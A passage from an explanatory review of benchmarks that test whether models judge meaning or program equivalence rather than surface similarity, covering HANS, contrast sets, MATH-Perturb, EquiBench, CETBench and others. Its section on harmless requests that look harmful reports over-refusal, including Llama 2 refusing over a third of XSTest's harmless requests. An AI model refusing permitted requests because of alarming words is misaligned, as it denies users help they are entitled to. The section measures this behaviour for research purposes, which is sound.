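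More recent models do fairly well without any such training. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability or a choice instead of writing text. It scored 85.0% on the 8,000 Wikipedia test pairs with no worked examples. BERT scored 90.4% on the Wikipedia pairs after training on PAWS; its 85.0% was on the Quora pairs. Jev's training data aren't public, so it may have seen PAWS. Its accuracy also depends on a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and moving the cut-off improved its results on some other datasets. Jev answers in a single step, so the result is little evidence about models that reason at length before they answer.

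### HANS and the three syntactic shortcuts

Researchers have built similar tests for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) *entails* another (the hypothesis), meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Entailment can hold in only one direction, and two sentences are equivalent when each entails the other.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using three shortcuts, and built a test set called HANS to find out. Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it in this table:

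| Shortcut | Rule | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Say "entailed" if every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Say "entailed" if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Say "entailed" if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept" |

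For each shortcut, McCoy's team wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, producing 30,000 pairs. The team chose words so that any noun could plausibly be the subject or object of any verb, which kept models from rejecting a hypothesis just because it was absurd, such as "The book read the student." They used only verbs that appeared in MNLI, the large inference dataset the models had trained on, at least 50 times in every construction needed.

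Training on MNLI encourages the shortcuts. The dataset has 2,158 pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can keep the rule and learn negation as an exception.

The four models trained on MNLI got nearly all the HANS pairs right when the shortcut gave the correct answer, but mostly scored under 10% when it gave the wrong one. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Ordinary online workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so the shortcuts don't explain their errors. Three linguists averaged 97%.

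Adding 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data sharply raised most of the models' scores. The models may have learned the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also left some kinds of sentence out of the added data and tested on those. BERT transferred what it had learned to some of them. But when the passive sentences that entail their hypothesis were left out, it scored 0% on them, probably because most of the passive sentences it had seen did not entail theirs. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with its reverse, the risk that the inverted test set in the previous section illustrated.

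Seven years later, BERT trained on MNLI in the standard way still fails HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT got 9.5% of the non-entailed pairs right for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequence and 5.3% for constituent. Its overall score was 52.4%, close to chance, because it nearly always answered "entailed". Of the shortcut-reduction methods that kept accuracy on the entailed pairs, the best raised the overall score only to 65.0%.

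Larger models do much better. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests several decision models on a sample of 300 HANS pairs. Every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored between 89% and 94%. Two models with fewer than a billion parameters handled lexical overlap well (81% to 99%) but got only 16% to 21% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right. Constituent pairs made up 160 of the 300, so the overall scores depend heavily on that one shortcut. HANS has been public since 2019, so training on similar sentences could also explain part of the larger models' success.

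Like PAWS, HANS fills only the similar row, with equal numbers of examples in both cells. It has no hypothesis that follows from the premise but uses different words.

### Contrast sets

Templates give a designer control but produce simple sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts edit items from existing tests by hand, changing each item as little as possible so that its correct answer changes. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*.

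One published example asks whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The claim is that uniforms should be worn at school, and the statement is that uniforms emphasise social divisions, so the answer is "against". If an editor changes "worn" to "banned" in the claim, the answer becomes "for". An inference dataset such as SNLI could use the same kind of edit. In SNLI, words such as "sleeping" and "cat" rarely appear in pairs labelled as entailment, so a model can use them to guess that a pair has a different label. A small edit that changes the answer usually leaves such words in place, which makes the guess wrong.

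Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets covering tasks such as reading comprehension and judging film reviews. For many of the datasets, creating around 1,000 items took about a week of one person's work. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

They argued that the people who built the dataset should make the edits by hand, because those people know which abilities it should test and crowd workers would find that hard to learn. Software can easily make edits that keep the answer, but to reliably make edits that change it, a program must already be able to do the task. They also advised against choosing edits by whether a particular model fails on them, as adversarial filtering does with questions, because the set would then be full of that model's quirks.

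Gardner and colleagues note that a wrong answer shows the model has learned the task incorrectly near that item, but right answers can't show that it has learned the task correctly, because an expert can write only a few of the possible edits. This limit applies to every test in this section.

In an equivalence benchmark, a contrast set made from paraphrases adds only pairs that are similarly worded but not equivalent. All other pairs come from the original dataset, which usually supplies pairs that are either similarly worded and equivalent or differently worded and inequivalent.

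In longer items, the position of an edit matters too. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) tested seven language models by altering one sentence in a document, either adding a negation, swapping a conjunction or replacing a name, and asking the models to rate how similar the original and edited documents were. Some models lowered the rating more when the change came early in the document. A benchmark that always put the changes near the start would overstate how well such a model detects them.

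### Different words, same meaning

The cell for dissimilar, equivalent pairs is harder to fill, since a designer can't get there with small edits. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* describes paying people to do it. Online workers received a sentence and had to write another that meant the same but looked as different as possible. A computer checked each attempt and showed them how much they would earn for it:

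reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

Here m is 1 if an inference model predicts that each sentence entails the other, and 0 if not. The term b is BLEURT, a similarity score from a neural network that usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1. The reward is in dollars. Workers earned about 99 cents for an equivalent sentence with a BLEURT score of −1, 25 cents for one with a score of 0, and less than a cent for one with a score of 0.5. They earned nothing for an unrelated sentence.

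People found this difficult. They made 5,007 attempts on 1,631 sentences, and 53% passed, meaning that the inference model classified the two sentences as equivalent and their BLEURT score was no higher than 0.5. Nobody succeeded on a quarter of the sentences. A language model trained on the same task passed 6% of its attempts on news sentences and 9% on tweets.

RoBERTa, trained on ordinary pairs from Twitter, did little better than chance on the human-written pairs, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.22 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Adding human and machine attempts to its training data raised the score to 0.53 on a held-out part of the set.

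The set also includes the failed attempts, so it has some dissimilar, inequivalent pairs. But pairs with higher BLEURT scores are still more likely to be equivalent, so the set doesn't decouple similarity from the label.

BLEURT is also an odd measure of surface similarity, because its makers trained it on human ratings of meaning. It scored "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." (sic) at −0.87, which would have earned the writer about 97 cents for adding two short words and dropping a letter. A designer who wants pairs that look different should also check them with a measure such as Jaccard similarity. The labels come from a model too, which marked "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!"

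### Setting two sentences against a third

In a *three-sentence design*, the first sentence is the anchor, the second is a paraphrase that shares few of the anchor's words, and the third shares nearly all the anchor's words but means something else. The model or similarity measure has to rate the paraphrase as closer to the anchor than the third sentence is.

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, tried this on automatic measures of translation quality that compare sentences using neural networks like BERT. They built 1,452 triples, each containing a news sentence (the anchor), a paraphrase that professional translators had made as free as possible, and a copy of the anchor whose nouns a program had shuffled at random. The paraphrases shared 49% of their words with the anchor, and the shuffled sentences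 shared 99%.

The measures clearly favoured the shuffled sentences over the paraphrases. Some shuffled sentences were nonsense, such as "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California", so a measure that only penalised bad grammar could have done better. Kaster and colleagues also tried 100 triples from PAWS, where the measures made almost no distinction but slightly favoured the paraphrase. Those triples tested reliance on word overlap less well, because even the least similar PAWS paraphrases shared 84% of their words with the anchor, against 94% for the non-paraphrases.

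Similarity measures can still rate two sentences as similar when swapping words has changed the meaning. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) shows one pair from PAWS that differs in word order but not in meaning, and one that swaps the winner and the loser. Seven measures, including BLEU and three based on neural networks, scored both pairs as similar. The paper's own method, which first extracts who did what to whom, scored them 1.00 and 0.48. This is a single example, and on two other collections of short sentences the method did 6 to 7 points worse than one of the neural measures.

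*Sentence Smith* (2025) uses the same three-sentence format to test text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to compare texts. One of its scores is the share of triples in which the paraphrase is closer to the original than the third sentence is. A model can't raise this score by rating everything as similar, because only the order of the two ratings counts.

Both comparisons in a triple are conflicting pairs, so a model that simply prefers less word overlap would get every triple right. The design leaves the agreeing cells empty, but a designer can get them from the same material. Take six sentences:

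1. Flights from New York to Florida
2. Flights to Florida from New York
3. Flights from Florida to New York
4. Flights to New York from Florida
5. Planes leaving NYC for the Sunshine State
6. Planes leaving the Sunshine State for NYC

They make eight pairs, two in each cell:

| | Equivalent | Inequivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar** | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 1 and 3; 2 and 4 |
| **Dissimilar** | 1 and 5; 3 and 6 | 1 and 6; 3 and 5 |

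Every similar pair has a Jaccard similarity of 1, and every dissimilar pair has a similarity of 0. Each sentence also appears equally often in equivalent and inequivalent pairs, so a model that sees only one sentence of a pair learns nothing about the label. If the set contained only sentences 1, 5 and 3 and the pairs between them, sentence 3 would appear only in inequivalent pairs.

The eight pairs still have the flaw that BLEU exposed in PAWS. The similar, equivalent pairs share three of their five two-word sequences and the similar, inequivalent pairs share two, so a rule that counts shared sequences labels all four similar pairs correctly. In a large benchmark, a designer could remove this clue by using several kinds of edit and matching the number of shared sequences across the two labels.

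### Word problems

Two mathematical word problems match if the same method solves both, just as two sentences match if they mean the same thing. The model solves each problem separately, without having to compare them. The researchers then check whether it used the original problem's method on the changed version, where that method no longer works.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection taken from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two slightly edited versions of each problem. The original method still worked after the *simple* edit, which was often just a new number, but failed after the *hard* edit. Both edits changed the final answer, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering the original one.

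In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter therefore has to sit in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three presenters in order, and 10 × 2 = 20 of them fit, because the middle person's two neighbours can present in either order, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

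The two kinds of edit left problems that looked about equally close to the originals. When the researchers used each edited problem to search for its original by embedding similarity, the original nearly always came first, whichever edit they had made. All the models did worse on the hard versions:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
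| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The drop doesn't prove that the models were reusing old methods, because the hard edits also made the problems harder. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to applying a remembered method without checking that it fitted. An edit that broke the old method but left an easy new one would separate the two explanations better. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones may have closed the gap.

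MATH-Perturb includes problems that look like the original and need the same method, and problems that look like the original but need a different one. It has no problems that look different but need the same method, which is the case the psychologists tested with their lightbulb and tumour stories.

GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), made only edits that preserve the solution method. They turned 100 primary-school problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed, and adding a sentence irrelevant to the solution lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The test covers only problems that look similar and share a method, not the other combinations of similarity and method. A model that reuses a remembered method whenever a problem looks familiar should therefore do well on it if it can redo the arithmetic.

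By 2026 some models had little trouble with such changes. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) gives results for 48 models in several languages. Some scores are 97% or 98% on the original problems and 96% to 97% on the new versions. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 97% on the originals runs from 91.5% to 99.0%, so a gap of a point or two is too small to count as evidence of memorisation.

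### Harmless requests that look harmful

Safety researchers use the same idea to test whether a chatbot refuses requests because of their meaning or because of alarming words. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 harmless requests that a model should answer and 200 harmful ones that it should usually refuse. The harmful requests reuse much of the wording of the harmless ones. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, but should usually refuse to explain how to kill a person.

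A model that refused whenever it saw an alarming word would refuse nearly everything in XSTest. It would get about 200 of the 450 requests right, or 44%, but would look perfect if testers checked only the harmful ones. A model that answered everything would get 250 right, or 56%. Testers therefore need to report results for harmful and harmless requests separately. In the original study, Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the harmless requests outright.

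The surface clue in XSTest is an alarming word, such as "kill". The benchmark includes both harmful and harmless requests that contain such a word, but few harmful requests in innocent language. A model could pass by learning that "kill" is fine next to "process" and still help someone who described a dangerous plan without alarming words.

OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger. A language model generated its 80,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests, to check that a model isn't simply answering everything. Among the models they tested, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. A high refusal rate on harmful requests could therefore mean either that a model recognises harm or only that it refuses readily.

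## Building pairs from programs

As Gardner and colleagues warned, software can't reliably change what a sentence means. Using programs instead of sentences largely removes this problem. A computer can run the original and edited versions on the same inputs, and a single different output proves that they are inequivalent. For example, the plus loop and the minus loop give different results for n = 4, so they can be labeled inequivalent without a human judge.

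Running two programs usually can't show that they are equivalent, because nobody can try every input, but a proof sometimes can. For example, the plus loop and the formula both return 0 when n is 0. When n goes up by one, the loop adds the old n to its result, and the formula's result also grows by n, because (n + 1)n/2 − n(n − 1)/2 = n. They therefore agree for every n from zero upwards. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but benchmark designers don't need one, because they can start from one program and apply edits that always preserve its behaviour, such as renaming a variable throughout.

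Programs also follow a strict grammar, so software can find every loop or comparison in a syntax tree, change it and write the code out again. SeqCoBench, EquiBench and CETBench all rely on this kind of automation, but they produce different mixtures of agreeing and conflicting pairs.

### SeqCoBench

Maveli and colleagues built SeqCoBench from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with tests. They aimed to change as many tokens as possible in edits that preserve a program's behaviour, and as few as possible in edits that alter it.

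The edits that preserve behaviour rename the most common variable, insert code that never runs, swap the two sides of a comparison, or convert one kind of loop into another. Converting the loop in the plus loop gives this:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        s = s + i
        i += 1
    return s
```

The edits that alter behaviour replace one operator or constant with its opposite, such as plus with minus, `>` with `<`, `and` with `or`, or `True` with `False`. Turning the plus loop into the minus loop changes one of its 24 tokens, while renaming `s` changes four. Among the edited copies, a smaller difference therefore tends to mean that the programs are inequivalent, whereas a smaller difference usually makes equivalence more likely.

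The test set has 4,415 pairs. In 1,860 of them the edit preserved behaviour, in 850 it altered behaviour, and the other 1,705 pair a program with an unrelated one. Maveli's team asked models whether each pair was equivalent and ranked the pairs by the probability the model gave to "yes". They scored each ranking by *average precision*. To calculate this, you go down the list, take the share of pairs so far that are equivalent each time you reach an equivalent one, and average those shares. A random order would score about 42%, the share of equivalent pairs in the set.

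| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 48.5% |
| CodeBLEU | 50.7% |
| ChrF, which counts shared runs of characters | 55.3% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 43.3% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 46.6% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion parameters | 50.8% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters | 70.9% |

Most of the language models did no better than the text-matching scores, and some did worse than a random order. Maveli's team concluded that the models had little grasp of what code does.

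The text measures could have scored low even if appearance was informative. Suppose a measure ranked pairs by similarity and sorted the three groups perfectly, with the 850 altered copies at the top, the 1,860 equivalent pairs next and the unrelated programs at the bottom. Its average precision would be only about 47%, because all 850 altered copies would rank above the first equivalent pair. Yet a rule that answered "equivalent" for pairs of intermediate similarity would get every pair right. The real groups overlap, but Maveli's team did find that text measures often scored altered copies above equivalent ones.

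The models' low scores also partly reflect how the researchers prompted them. The versions of CodeLlama and StarCoder2 they used had not been trained to follow instructions. When the prompt included one solved example of each label, StarCoder2 rose from 50.8% to 97.8% and the larger CodeLlama from 46.6% to 92.5%. The examples may have clarified the task, or they may have taught the models that very small edits are usually labeled "inequivalent". Three newer models, including GPT-4o mini, scored 84% to 85% without examples. Stronger models now judge edits of this kind accurately, even in sequence. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) chained one to five of them, and the best model judged 99.7% of pairs correctly.

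Maveli's team also fine-tuned two models on every kind of edit except one, then tested them on the omitted kind. The team reports that the models improved on edits that preserve behaviour but still struggled with edits that alter it. A model that had learned to ignore small differences would show the same pattern.

### How EquiBench makes its pairs

Wei and colleagues considered edits like SeqCoBench's too simple to challenge good models. They built EquiBench using compilers and other tools that make deeper changes to programs, along with solutions submitted to programming contests. The benchmark has 2,400 pairs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. Each category has its own definition of equivalence, which is included in the prompt.

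**Dead-code removal.** Dead code has no effect on what a program does. In one published pair of C programs, the program on the left sets `c` to 1 only if two pointers hold the same address. This never happens, because one points to an array and the other to a separate variable. The program on the right replaces the condition with `true`, so it sets `c` to 1 and the two programs are not equivalent.

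To make such pairs in bulk, Wei's team generated random C programs and used a compiler's analysis to sort pieces of code into dead and live. Deleting a dead piece gives an equivalent pair, and deleting a live one gives an inequivalent pair. Under their strict definition, equivalent programs must match in internal state at every corresponding point, as well as in output. Both kinds of pair consist of a program and a shortened copy, so a model has to work out whether the missing code mattered.

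**Compiler scheduling.** A CUDA program splits its work among many threads that run at once. A compiler called TVM can write the same calculation in many ways by reordering loops, splitting them into blocks or moving data between kinds of memory. One pair multiplies a matrix by a vector. In the simple version, each thread takes one row and adds up the products along it. In the other, the threads work through the vector 32 numbers at a time:

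1. Copy the next 32 numbers into fast shared memory.
2. Wait until every thread has finished copying.
3. Add the corresponding products to each row's running sum.
4. Wait again before starting on the next 32 numbers.

Both versions give the same answer apart from rounding errors, which don't count under the definition, but their code looks very different. Inequivalent pairs in this category come from different calculations.

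OpenAI's o3-mini correctly called the two versions in this pair equivalent. Wei's team then made two broken versions, each missing one wait. Deleting the first wait let threads read numbers before they had arrived, and deleting the second let fast threads overwrite numbers that slower ones still needed. The model called both broken versions equivalent too. Once the researchers hinted that synchronisation commands were missing, it gave the right answer and explained the fault. The experiment covered one model and one pair, and the hint pointed straight at the edit, but it shows that a model can correctly answer "equivalent" without checking the details.

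**Superoptimisation.** Assembly code is a readable form of the instructions a processor carries out. An ordinary compiler translates a program into assembly and tidies the result, while a *superoptimiser* searches a large space of instruction sequences for a better one. In one pair, both programs count how many bits of a number are 1. The compiler's version loops over the bits, and the superoptimiser's uses `popcnt`, an instruction that counts the 1s directly.

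The superoptimiser, Stoke, runs its candidates on test inputs and then tries to prove that a surviving candidate matches the original. Wei's team labelled a pair equivalent if the proof succeeded and inequivalent if the candidate failed a test. Only the registers that hold the result have to match. Because the same search produces candidates for both labels, a model can't get the label just by recognising that a superoptimiser wrote the code.

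**Contest submissions.** Two accepted solutions to the same contest problem form an equivalent pair, and an accepted solution with a rejected one forms an inequivalent pair. The model also sees the problem description. These two functions both return the nth Fibonacci number:

```python
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
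    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

**Renaming.** A tool replaces the variable names in a contest solution, which removes any hints the names gave about the program's purpose. Renaming everything in the plus loop, for example, could give this:

```python
def b(a):
    c = 0
    for d in range(a):
        c = c + d
    return c
```

The sixth category combines the last two methods, so its programs use different algorithms and also have new variable names.

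### What models scored on EquiBench

The table gives the average and best scores in each category.

| Category | Average of 19 models | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-code removal | 49.0% | 76.2% | o4-mini |
| Compiler scheduling | 53.4% | 63.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Superoptimisation | 66.7% | 84.5% | o3-mini |
| Contest submissions, renamed | 68.5% | 88.5% | o4-mini |
| Contest submissions | 68.6% | 89.0% | o4-mini |
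| Renaming | 78.1% | 96.5% | o4-mini |
| All categories | 64.0% | 82.3% | o4-mini |

Adding new names to contest submissions made almost no difference (68.6% against 68.5%), so the models weren't depending much on names there.

The four best models, OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best of the others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 67.0%. Prompting didn't close the gap for GPT-4o, whose score fell from 65.0% to 62.5% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and rose only to 66.5% when the prompt contained four solved examples.

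Using Moss, Wei's team found that as programs looked more alike, accuracy rose on equivalent pairs and fell on inequivalent ones. Both trends were statistically significant at the 5% level. Some of the trend on equivalent pairs could come from the mixture of categories, which differ in difficulty as well as similarity. Renamed copies look alike and are easy to match, while rescheduled CUDA programs look different and are hard to match. Repeating the analysis within each category would show how much of the trend comes from the mixture.

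Based on these results, Wei and colleagues recommended that future benchmarks emphasise conflicting pairs, meaning programs that look different but are equivalent and programs that look alike but aren't. They expected such benchmarks to be harder and more diagnostic. The advice is a sensible correction to sets full of agreeing pairs, but following it to the extreme would produce an inverted set, so the four cells should stay equal in size.

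*Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) used EquiBench to test a model that had been trained to compare programs in a different language, Haskell. The training helped considerably with contest submissions and renaming, but little or not at all with dead code, assembly and CUDA. Skill at comparing one kind of program evidently doesn't carry over to all the others, so an average over the six categories can hide large differences.

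### CETBench

CETBench comes from Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. They took Python solutions from CodeContests, a collection of about 10,000 programming contest problems, and formed four kinds of starting pair:

- two identical copies of a correct solution (400 pairs)
- two different correct solutions to the same problem (2,000 pairs)
- a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem (2,000 pairs)
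- correct solutions to two different problems (400 pairs)

A program then applied between one and five random edits to each pair. There are seven types of edit, and each has a version that preserves behaviour and a version that breaks it:

| Edit | Preserving version | Breaking version |
|---|---|---|
| Swap `if` and `else` | Negate the condition and swap the two branches | Negate the condition only |
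| Turn `for` into `while` | Convert the loop correctly | Convert it with a mistake, such as starting the counter at 1 instead of 0 |
| Rewrite a condition | `a < b` becomes `not (a >= b)` | `a < b` becomes `a >= b` |
| Rename a variable | Rename it everywhere | Give one occurrence a different name from the rest |
| Invert a true/false variable | Flip its starting value and negate every use | Flip its starting value only |
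| Reorder statements | Swap two that don't affect each other | Swap two where one depends on the other |
| Split up an expression | Compute `a + b - c` as `t = a + b`, then `t - c` | Compute `t = a + b`, then `t + b - c` |

SeqCoBench always labels a pair "equivalent" if the edit renames a variable and "inequivalent" if it flips an operator. CETBench uses each type of edit under both labels, so recognising the type isn't enough. A model can still spot some broken copies without comparing the two programs. For instance, if one use of a variable has a mismatched name, the program may refer to a name that is never defined. When Oza and colleagues left out renaming, GPT-4o's accuracy on broken copies fell from 81.0% to 75.5%.

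Oza's team ran every edited program on the original problem's tests. They kept a preserving edit only if the program still passed them all, and a breaking edit only if it failed at least one. Equivalent and inequivalent starting pairs each have equal numbers of preserved and broken versions. Half of the unedited pairs are equivalent, but only a quarter of the edited ones are, because breaking edits make equivalent pairs inequivalent, while inequivalent pairs stay inequivalent after either kind of edit. A model that always output "inequivalent" would therefore get 75% of the edited pairs right. To correct for this, the team also calculated a balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

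Before any edits, Mistral 7B recognised all the identical copies as equivalent. After breaking edits to one copy, it noticed the difference in 0.2% of pairs. Its balanced accuracy on the whole set fell from 76.3% to 68.3%. The stronger models barely moved on that measure:

| Model | Balanced accuracy before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 85.7% |
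| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.7% | 83.9% |

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, rose from 84.7% to 89.5% on the plain average of the eight groups, because the pairs in most of those groups are inequivalent after editing. The paper's title therefore describes the small open models fairly well but the three GPT models poorly. For the GPT models, the interesting changes are in the individual groups of pairs.

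The next table covers the edited pairs that started as identical copies or as two different correct solutions. The last column gives the overall accuracy on these 2,400 pairs, calculated from the four accuracies and the number of pairs in each group.

| Model | Copies, preserved | Copies, broken | Two solutions, preserved | Two solutions, broken | All 2,400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 0.2% | 86.5% | 16.5% | 51% |
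| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0% | 30.5% | 76.9% | 39.7% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 77% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% | 70.7% | 78.4% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% | 54.8% | 92.6% | 77% |

Mistral scored 51%, about the same as guessing, because it called nearly all pairs equivalent if the programs addressed the same problem. GPT-5.1, by contrast, caught most broken copies but recognised only 54.8% of the equivalent pairs that used different solutions. Appearance alone doesn't explain its errors, because a model that relied on appearance would have done badly on the broken copies too. GPT-5.1 seems to have answered "inequivalent" when it couldn't match two algorithms.

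That habit also inflates GPT-5.1's 92.6% on broken pairs of different solutions. Before the edits, when those same pairs were equivalent, it had already called 49.6% of them inequivalent. It could have scored 49.6% on the broken pairs by repeating those answers, without noticing any edits. If it did repeat them, it found the fault in about 85% of the remaining pairs. When Oza's team read models' written reasoning, they found that models often gave the right answer about a broken pair but blamed the difference between the algorithms, not the edit that caused the fault.

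Asking GPT-5.1 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on equivalent pairs of different solutions from 54.8% to 62.5%, and on preserved copies from 90.5% to 99.5%. Matching programs across languages was harder. When one solution was in Java and the other in Python, GPT-5.1 recognised 49.0% of equivalent pairs after editing.

Oza's team also tried ASTNN, an older clone detector that compares syntax trees. It scored about 50% whether they trained it on edited or unedited pairs. This score is weak evidence that CETBench lacks surface cues, because the version trained on unedited pairs also called every pair of solutions to different problems equivalent, and such programs should be easy to tell apart by their trees.

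### Training on edited pairs

Oza and colleagues then trained three small open models on an equal mix of edited and unedited pairs. Mistral's balanced accuracy on edited pairs rose from 68.3% to 80.0%. DeepSeek-Coder, which had labeled almost every pair equivalent, improved from 50.6% to 86.5%. Mistral detected 77.0% of the broken copies, up from 0.2%.

The mix of edited and unedited training pairs affected the results. DeepSeek-Coder trained only on unedited pairs still caught none of the broken copies. Mistral trained only on edited pairs labelled identical programs in the unedited set as equivalent less than half the time (44.5% and 42.0% in the two groups of identical pairs). Three quarters of the edited training pairs were inequivalent, so the model had apparently learned to predict inequivalence even when the programs matched character for character.

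Some of the gains carried over to harder contest problems. After training on easy problems only, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on edited pairs rose from 66.6% to 75.6% at the hardest level that Oza's team tried. But the edits came from the same seven types in training and testing, so the results don't show whether the models would catch other kinds of fault. The thousands of easy test pairs also came from solutions to only 8 problems, with another 40 used for training and 8 for checking progress.

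### Which combinations each benchmark covers

The construction of the three benchmarks gives a rough idea of where their pairs fall in the four-cell table:

| Benchmark | Similar, equivalent | Similar, inequivalent | Dissimilar, equivalent | Dissimilar, inequivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqCoBench (test set) | 1,860 preserved copies | 850 altered copies | None by design | 1,705 unrelated programs |
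| EquiBench | Dead code removed; renamed copies | Live code removed | Rescheduled and superoptimised programs; contest solutions | Different CUDA calculations; rejected submissions |
| CETBench (after editing) | 200 preserved copies | 200 broken copies | 1,000 preserved pairs of solutions | 1,000 broken pairs of solutions; 400 solutions to different problems |

The entries are approximate because pairs in the same category can vary in how alike the programs look. Two contest solutions can be nearly identical, and a superoptimiser may change only a line or two. For this reason, the table omits CETBench's 2,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, although Oza's team notes that many are similar in structure and differ by a subtle error.

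In about 81% of SeqCoBench's test pairs, surface similarity agrees with equivalence, so a model that called every edited copy equivalent and every unrelated program inequivalent would get about 81% right. The benchmark also has no pairs of programs that solve the same task with different algorithms, so it can't test whether a model recognises equivalence when two programs look different.

EquiBench covers all four combinations of label and similarity and has equal numbers of each label in every category, but similarity can still predict the label within a category. For example, two schedules of the same CUDA calculation probably share more code than two different calculations do. Wei's team already has a Moss score for each pair, so counting the labels in narrow bands of similarity would show whether this happens.

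In CETBench, the copies and the pairs of different solutions together come closest to a decoupled set. Half of the 400 copies are equivalent, and so are half of the 2,000 pairs of solutions, so knowing which group a pair belongs to doesn't help predict its label. The full set is unbalanced because the other 2,400 pairs are all inequivalent. A designer could therefore get a better test by using only these 2,400 copies and solution pairs, though a check with BLEU or Moss might still show that breaking edits change fewer tokens than preserving ones.

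Pairs of equivalent but dissimilar programs are the hardest to make automatically, and programs that people wrote independently are a good source of them. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that o4-mini did well on synthetic pairs but much worse on human-written ones. On Python, it recognised 80% of equivalent pairs and 93% of inequivalent ones. But on average, the models in that study leaned towards "equivalent", so GPT-5.1's tendency on CETBench isn't universal.

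### Models from 2026 and equivalence proofs

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of programs in two small languages they designed to look unfamiliar. One language replaces the usual symbols, and the other also reverses the conditions of loops and `if` statements. Every pair is equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would score perfectly. Each model answered correctly on at least 66% of the pairs.

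Since a correct answer on such a set shows little, the researchers also asked the model for proofs that a computer can check. The model splits both programs into matching fragments and states, for each pair of fragments, what must be true before they run and what will be true afterwards. One checker tests each statement, and another tests whether the statements combine into a proof about the whole programs.

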